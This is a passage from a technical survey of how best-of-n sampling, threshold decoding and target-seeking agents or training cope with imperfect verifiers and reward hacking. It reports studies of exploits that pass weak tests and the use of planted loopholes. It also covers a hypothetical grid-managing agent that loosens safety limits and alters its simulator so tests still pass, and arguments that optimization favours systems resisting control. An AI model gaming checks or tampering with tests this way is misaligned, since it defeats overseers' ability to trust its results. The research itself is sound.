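With ten draws, the system solves the task almost as often as it would with a perfect check. Iyengar proves that the gap between the two success rates is at most N times the false positive rate, where N is the maximum number of draws, so a trial that allows few draws and counts only successes can miss the problem. Allowing fewer draws reduces the number of exploits the system returns only by reducing the number of answers of any kind. If an exploit does more than a tenth as much harm as an honest solution does good, the system should not attempt this prompt.

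### When another attempt does more harm than good

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) appears to have been the first paper to state this ceiling for language models. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The original unit tests were the check, and much larger hidden test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, were the gold reward. In one task, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, a program that cut off the decimals passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

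Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for errors. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. Computation didn't affect the score. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough penalties, it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command families, errors grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. They found no explanation for why these families differed from the others.

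Limiting the number of attempts helps because later attempts go disproportionately to hard tasks, as in Yin and colleagues' trial with images. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama solves easy tasks on 87% of attempts and hard ones on 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these numbers.

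| Attempt | Tasks that end with a correct program | Tasks that end with a wrong program | Share of programs accepted at this attempt that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

The first attempt is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong program is less than 5.1 times the benefit of a correct one. The limit falls to 1.4 times for the second attempt and 0.7 times for the third.

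Human experts found the same pattern in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. The experts judged 28% of passing answers to be wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. A 72-billion-parameter language model judged only 7%, 10% and 13% of the same answers to be wrong. A check that compares only the final result misses some errors of this kind. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and drawing more samples didn't make them rarer.

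Rejecting a correct answer seems less serious when the system can recover by drawing again, but more draws can't help if the check rejects every correct solution. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but weren't sure that it happens in practice. It does when language models write the checks. According to *VerifierBench* (2026), 88–96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong. The system should therefore try each check on a known correct solution before using it.

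### How often exploits get through

The 91% in the example depends on an assumed exploit rate, and some recent measurements of that rate are far lower. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies best-of-n to each step an agent takes. A judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking (0.7% of those that used best-of-n and 0.9% of the others). *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 60 of 700 programs showed signs of hacking, mostly stored sample answers, but 59 of the 60 failed all the hidden tests. These counts cover recognizable cheating but not ordinary bugs that the tests miss, which Stroebl and colleagues' counts include.

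On hard prompts, honest solutions are scarcer and exploits may be more common. Both changes raise the share of exploits among accepted answers. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played three puzzle games with planted loopholes, and most models used the loopholes more as the puzzles got harder.

Better tests lower f, but developers have to confirm that a new test works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines a repair process in which a language model judges whether an added test blocks a known exploit. In 61 cases where the model judged the exploit blocked, running the tests gave a conclusive result, and the model was wrong in 30 of them.

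The false positive rate also depends on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A weaker model can still have a larger share of errors among its passing programs, because it writes more wrong programs in the first place. Suppose all correct programs pass, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With those false positive rates, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

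An engineer can correct for this by moving the threshold when the check uses a graded score, but unit tests have no threshold to move. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, they did so under only 9.

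### Asking more judges

When the check is a language model's verdict, a system can ask the model several times and count the votes. Iyengar shows that this raises the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when the extra votes multiply the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting didn't help, because acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64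 candidates per question, the system answered 4.8 percentage points more questions correctly.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises mathematical proofs. It stops searching at the end of a round once a proof gets full marks in all 16 judgements, a stricter check than a majority vote. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave full credit on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. On those two, the system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both scored the proofs too high, by about two points in total. Moshkov and colleagues think the models tend to miss the same errors, in which case adding votes from similar models wouldn't fix the problem.

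### Graded verifiers and the ROC curve

The two rules differ again when the verifier scores answers from 0 to 10. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare them most directly in *ROC-n-reroll*, for the case where answers are either right or wrong and the score is imperfect. They call threshold decoding "rejection sampling".

Their analysis uses the verifier's ROC curve for a single question, which plots the true positive rate t against the false positive rate f at each possible threshold. The strictest thresholds, which almost no answers pass, are at the bottom left, and the most lenient are at the top right. The slope at any point is how common the threshold score is among correct answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. If the slope never rises as the threshold falls, the curve is concave, which means that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct.

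For a concave curve, Dorner and colleagues prove that threshold decoding is at least as accurate as best-of-n when both use the same number of draws on average. As the number of draws grows, both approach the same accuracy. If the curve starts at the bottom-left corner with slope k, that limit is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Suppose 20% of answers are correct. Wrong answers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Correct answers score higher on average, with a fraction s² of them scoring below s. A correct answer is then about twice as likely as a wrong one to score near 1, so k is 2 and the limit is 33.3%.

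| Draws (average for the threshold) | Threshold decoding | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 32.7% | 32.2% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The threshold is ahead because it gets more selection out of each draw. This isn't protection against overoptimization, since with a concave curve neither rule ever loses accuracy by selecting harder. Loosening the threshold until its answers match the average percentile of best-of-4 means it needs only 2.5 draws on average, but its lead shrinks from 1.9 percentage points to 0.2.

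Overoptimization requires a curve that isn't concave, which can happen when wrong answers dominate the highest scores. The theorem doesn't apply to such a curve, and getting more selection from each draw can be a disadvantage. If only wrong answers reach the very highest scores, k is zero and the accuracy of both rules falls toward zero.

In the experiments, language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote answers to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems and scored them from 0 to 10. For individual questions, the researchers estimated the ROC curve from 1,000 answers, and the formulas closely predicted the accuracy of both threshold decoding and best-of-n. On one question, threshold decoding was more accurate at equal compute even though the curve wasn't entirely concave. Across the full test sets, threshold decoding was also more accurate at small budgets, but best-of-n caught up at larger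 budgets. Threshold decoding could draw at most 25 answers per question, and a question with no accepted answer counted as wrong.

Even when the threshold was a perfect score, the strictest setting, an answer often met it after a few draws. At that point the graded verifier works like a pass/fail check, and further draws can at best match the top score.

In Iyengar's data, best-of-n did better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Returning the highest-scoring of two or more attempts fixed more problems than picking at random among those that passed a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. But both rules had the same maximum number of attempts, whereas in Dorner and colleagues' comparison, the attempts saved by stopping early could be used to meet a stricter threshold.

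### Why small budgets don't predict large ones

With few draws, a rule mostly avoids the lowest-scoring answers, so its accuracy depends on the top-right end of the ROC curve. As the number of draws grows, accuracy comes to depend only on the highest-scoring answers, which correspond to the bottom-left end. Knowing the curve's shape at one end is little help in predicting its shape at the other.

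Dorner and colleagues prove that measuring the accuracy of threshold decoding up to any given budget cannot rule out an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. Even if the engineer knows that the accuracy curve is concave and still rising, accuracy could stop improving at once or continue to 100%. They also prove that two verifiers can give almost identical best-of-n results up to any chosen n and still end at opposite extremes. In one GSM8K example, several verifiers gave about the same best-of-n accuracy up to three draws, but the results diverged after that.

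An engineer therefore can't choose a strict threshold by extending a curve measured at lenient ones.

### Limits on how far selection can go

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on coverage, the average increase in the probability of the returned answers. Plain threshold decoding has a coverage of 91 on the hard prompt above. With a pass/fail check, the rule can't be made less selective, so it exceeds any limit below 91.

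Their alternative sometimes returns an answer that failed the check. With a coverage limit of 10 on the hard prompt, it would do so 68% of the time. Exploits would make up 29% of its output instead of 91%, but honest solutions that pass would make up only 3%. Stopping after 35 draws and returning a failing answer if none has passed gives almost the same result for the same average number of draws.

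Mukherjee and colleagues compare each rule with the most accurate one that the limit allows. They find three ranges:

- Under a tight limit, loosening it widens the gap, because the ideal rule improves faster than one that relies on an imperfect check.
- In a middle range, the gap can shrink if the check is accurate enough, as measured by t − f.
- Under a loose limit, the gap stays constant, and plain threshold decoding does as well as their alternative.

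Experiments with two Qwen3 models followed this pattern. For systems that draw answers in batches, the researchers recommend their rule when the limit is tight and best-of-n when it is loose. A large batch can push best-of-n past a tight limit, while their rule stays within it at any batch size.

The framework always returns an answer, so it can reduce exploits only by returning more answers that failed the check. A system that can abstain would do better to return nothing in those cases.

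## Agents and training methods that aim for a target instead of a maximum

Best-of-n and threshold decoding choose among answers a language model has already written. Some researchers apply the idea of "good enough" earlier, to agents that plan many actions ahead or to the training of the language model itself. A threshold sets only a minimum score, but several of these designs aim for a specific level, so a score above that level also counts as a miss.

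### Passing a target from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent with a model of its environment and one or more measures that add up over the task, such as apples bought or money spent. The user sets a target for the expected totals, which can be exact numbers or a range. For example, the user could ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each.

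Suppose a shopping agent has two days to get five apples on average. On the first day it can order a delivery, which brings two or six apples with equal probability, or do nothing. On the second day it can buy zero, two or four more. It would proceed as follows:

1. Work out the expected totals that each first action allows. Ordering allows 4 to 8, and doing nothing allows 0 to 4.
2. Choose to order, because 5 lies within that range. (If no range contained the target, the agent would choose at random between an action that falls short and one that overshoots.)
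3. Note that 5 is a quarter of the way from 4 to 8. After the delivery, the agent can still add 0 to 4 apples, so its new target is a quarter of the way along that range, which is 1.
4. Toss a coin between buying zero apples and buying two.

The agent ends up with three apples on average after a small delivery and seven after a large one, so the overall average is five. Subtracting the delivery from the target doesn't work here, though it seems more natural, because the agent can't return apples. After a delivery of two, it would buy three more on average, but after a delivery of six, it would already be over the target, so the overall average would be 5.5.

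Dima and colleagues prove that their method meets any achievable target if the model of the environment is correct and the task never returns to an earlier state. When the target covers several measures, the agent finds a few reference strategies whose expected totals surround a point in the target range, and mixes actions to keep its own expected totals between theirs.

### How a target limits the use of a trick

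Suppose the agent can also trick the counter on the second day into recording 100 apples that don't exist. A maximizer would do this every time. The agent's target for the second day is still one apple, so it can use the trick at most 1% of the time without overshooting on average. In general, if a measure can't fall below zero, an agent that keeps its average at a target t can use a trick worth s at most t/s of the time.

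The limit tightly restricts tricks with extreme scores but doesn't restrict those with modest scores. If the trick recorded a single apple, the agent could use it every time and meet the target exactly. Even 1% of the time may be too often if the trick does serious harm.

More than one action can usually meet the target, and Dima and colleagues propose choosing among them with safety in mind. The agent could prefer actions that keep the total predictable, resemble what people do in similar tasks, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria too, and suggest choosing partly at random while favouring actions that score well on them.

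### Early experiments

In 2023 an intern working with Jobst Heitzig, one of this agent's designers, built a single-measure version of it into Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns from experience how much reward each action leads to. The tests used a repeated choice among slot machines, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room with an exit.

In the simplest version, a setting determined how far between the worst and the best action the agent should aim at every step. Average reward rose in proportion to this setting on the slot machines but roughly with its square in the boat race, so the setting alone didn't determine what total reward the agent would reach.

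Other versions carried a target from step to step. Subtracting each reward from the target gave more stable results than the rescaling in the apple example, even though only rescaling guarantees the right average in theory. Rescaling needs accurate estimates of the lowest and highest achievable totals, and the learned estimates were too low. In one variant, rescaling took a million training steps to match subtraction on the slot machines and the boat race, and that variant did poorly in the empty room.

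A maximizer only needs its value estimates to rank the best action first, whereas an agent with a target needs the estimates themselves to be accurate. The same difference applies to best-of-n, which only needs the best response to score highest, and a raw-score threshold, which needs the scores to be accurate.

The experiments measured how close the average reward came to the target, but they had no separate gold reward that could reveal hacking. SatisfIA, the project that continued this research, describes its work as exploratory and without clear conclusions in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*.

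### Training a language model to a level

Training experiments provide more direct evidence on overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely the generated line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

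When the researchers trained on either proxy alone, gold reward rose and then fell. They call the proxy reward at which gold reward peaked the "proxy point". Because the two proxies were correlated, the best combination of them differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results of all these runs and used its highest point as the pair of targets.

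They then compared five training goals, with five runs of each:

| Training goal | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Maximize a weighted sum of the proxies, with a limit on KL divergence | Lower than the best two |
| Minimize the distance from both targets, with fixed weights | Lower than the best two |
| Maximize a weighted sum, with each proxy at or below its target | Lower than the best two |
| Stay close to the base model, with each proxy at or above its target | Second best |
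| Stay close to the base model, with each proxy equal to its target | Best at the end, by a small margin |

The last two methods adjust each proxy's weight during training, raising it when the proxy's score is below its target. When the score is above the target, the fourth method can reduce the weight to zero, while the fifth can make it negative, which pushes the score back down. With the fourth method, the intent score kept rising past its target, which Moskovitz and colleagues think may explain that method's slightly worse result.

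The level of the targets also mattered. With targets 10% lower, gold reward improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, and with targets 10% higher it also ended up worse. Finding the right targets took ten training runs and access to the gold reward. The researchers also gave the first two methods ten runs to choose their weights. A variant that searched for the targets during a single, longer run also performed well, though one of its searches ended with a pair of targets that wasn't the best.

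These results support aiming for a measured level, but they don't favour a threshold over best-of-n. With one proxy and one prompt, the best two methods would ideally produce exponential weighting, which best-of-n closely approximates. An engineer could get nearly the same effect at inference by choosing the n at which the average proxy reward reaches the proxy point.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) extends the method to a single learned reward model and finds the proxy point by comparison with a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues warned that this kind of training guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the models produced during training, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem, but its levels are minimums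 that scores may exceed.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong raised a well-known objection to satisficing agents in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One of his examples is an agent whose goal is an expected nine paperclips. It meets that goal once it is 90% sure of having made ten, so it has no need to make more or keep counting. But if the agent can modify itself, an easy way to reach its goal is to become a maximizer, which would almost certainly make at least nine.

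The argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable option for such an agent, not that the agent would prefer it to making ten paperclips. This may be little reassurance, since nothing in the goal rules out becoming a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about quantilizers, which have no special reason to keep their selection rule when they improve themselves or build new agents.

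Heitzig proposes aiming for exactly the target level instead of at least that level. In the apple example without the trick, a maximizer gets eight apples on average, which meets a goal of at least five but not a goal of exactly five.

An exact target doesn't fully prevent maximizing, because the agent could randomize. If it became a maximizer with probability 5/8 and otherwise got no apples, it would still average five. Ruling out such gambles takes further criteria, such as Dima and colleagues' preference for predictable totals.

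A target range with no upper limit brings back the original problem, at least at first. Dima and colleagues note that their agent may narrow such a range over time, so that later targets fall below the maximum.

### The cost of optimizing less

Google DeepMind considers satisficers and quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It accepts the intuition that finding a hack takes more optimization than finding the desired behaviour. But it expects these methods to reduce performance too much, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. It gives no measurements of this loss and notes that most such methods have not been tested in frontier systems.

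DeepMind sees more promise in limiting what the agent optimizes for. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If training rewards the whole sequence, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. DeepMind instead proposes training each step separately and having an overseer reward tests that look useful. The overseer doesn't need to spot the possible cheat, because weak tests won't look especially useful. According to DeepMind, this can prevent hacks that take several steps, based on experiments with language model agents.

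*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI. It argues that strong optimization favours systems that keep themselves running and resist control, because both behaviours help them score well.

Lost performance is a weaker objection when the target applies only to finished answers, because a stopping rule decides which answer to return without changing the language model's abilities. In the earlier percentile example, nearly doubling the acceptance rate lowered the win rate by less than three points. The loss is much larger on tasks where good answers are very rare. Aiming lower can even improve performance when proxy reward has stopped tracking gold reward, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment.

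### When strong optimization leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward for outcomes. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

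Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's true preferences a safe proxy must contain:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × KL(V‖q)

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. V is the lowest acceptable true value, and q is roughly the value that results when the agent pursues an arbitrary goal with great skill. The KL term measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q.

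If V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the KL term is 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two given outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which would be expensive but possible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives.

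The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help the agent predict the value of another. In a second version, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, though real reward models may generalize in ways that neither version covers.

They also prove that limited optimization can help. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designer provides, there is some proxy and some amount of optimization pressure that make the agent do better than it would with no information. The proof limits pressure with a KL penalty, so it doesn't support thresholds in particular. It also doesn't establish how much pressure is right for a proxy that a developer already has.

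The main theorem covers only maximizers, so it doesn't establish whether an agent with a target would be safe. The level of the target would matter, because a target of zero outages is already the maximum and would give the grid agent the same reason to loosen the limits as a maximizer has.

### What carries over to finished answers

The results about catastrophe and self-modification depend on the agent being able to plan. Marklund and colleagues' agent can search every possible policy, while best-of-n can only return a response the base model wrote. The stopping rule is also ordinary code outside the language model, so the model can't rewrite it unless the model is running as an agent with access to that code. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained model with fixed weights might behave like a maximizer.

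An engineer can still undo the protection by tightening the threshold. According to *Embedded Agency*, making a quantilizer stricter seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

A decoding rule could also aim for an average score, but this would limit hacks less than it does in the apple example. In the search-theory example, 1% of answers score 3 but are worth only 0.2. A rule that aims for an average score of 0.95 could return these overrated answers up to 32% of the time, compared with about 9% for the simple threshold of 0.90.

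None of these selection rules reliably removes a hack that the base model already produces often. Suppose training has rewarded padding, so that 60% of a model's answers are padded. If padded and plain answers pass the threshold equally often, 60% of the returned answers will be padded, whatever the sampling budget. If the scorer still passes 50% of padded answers but only 20% of plain ones, the share rises to 79%. A more lenient threshold can bring the share back toward 60%, but getting it below 60% takes a scorer that penalizes padding. Training to a target level could help earlier, by stopping before padding becomes common.
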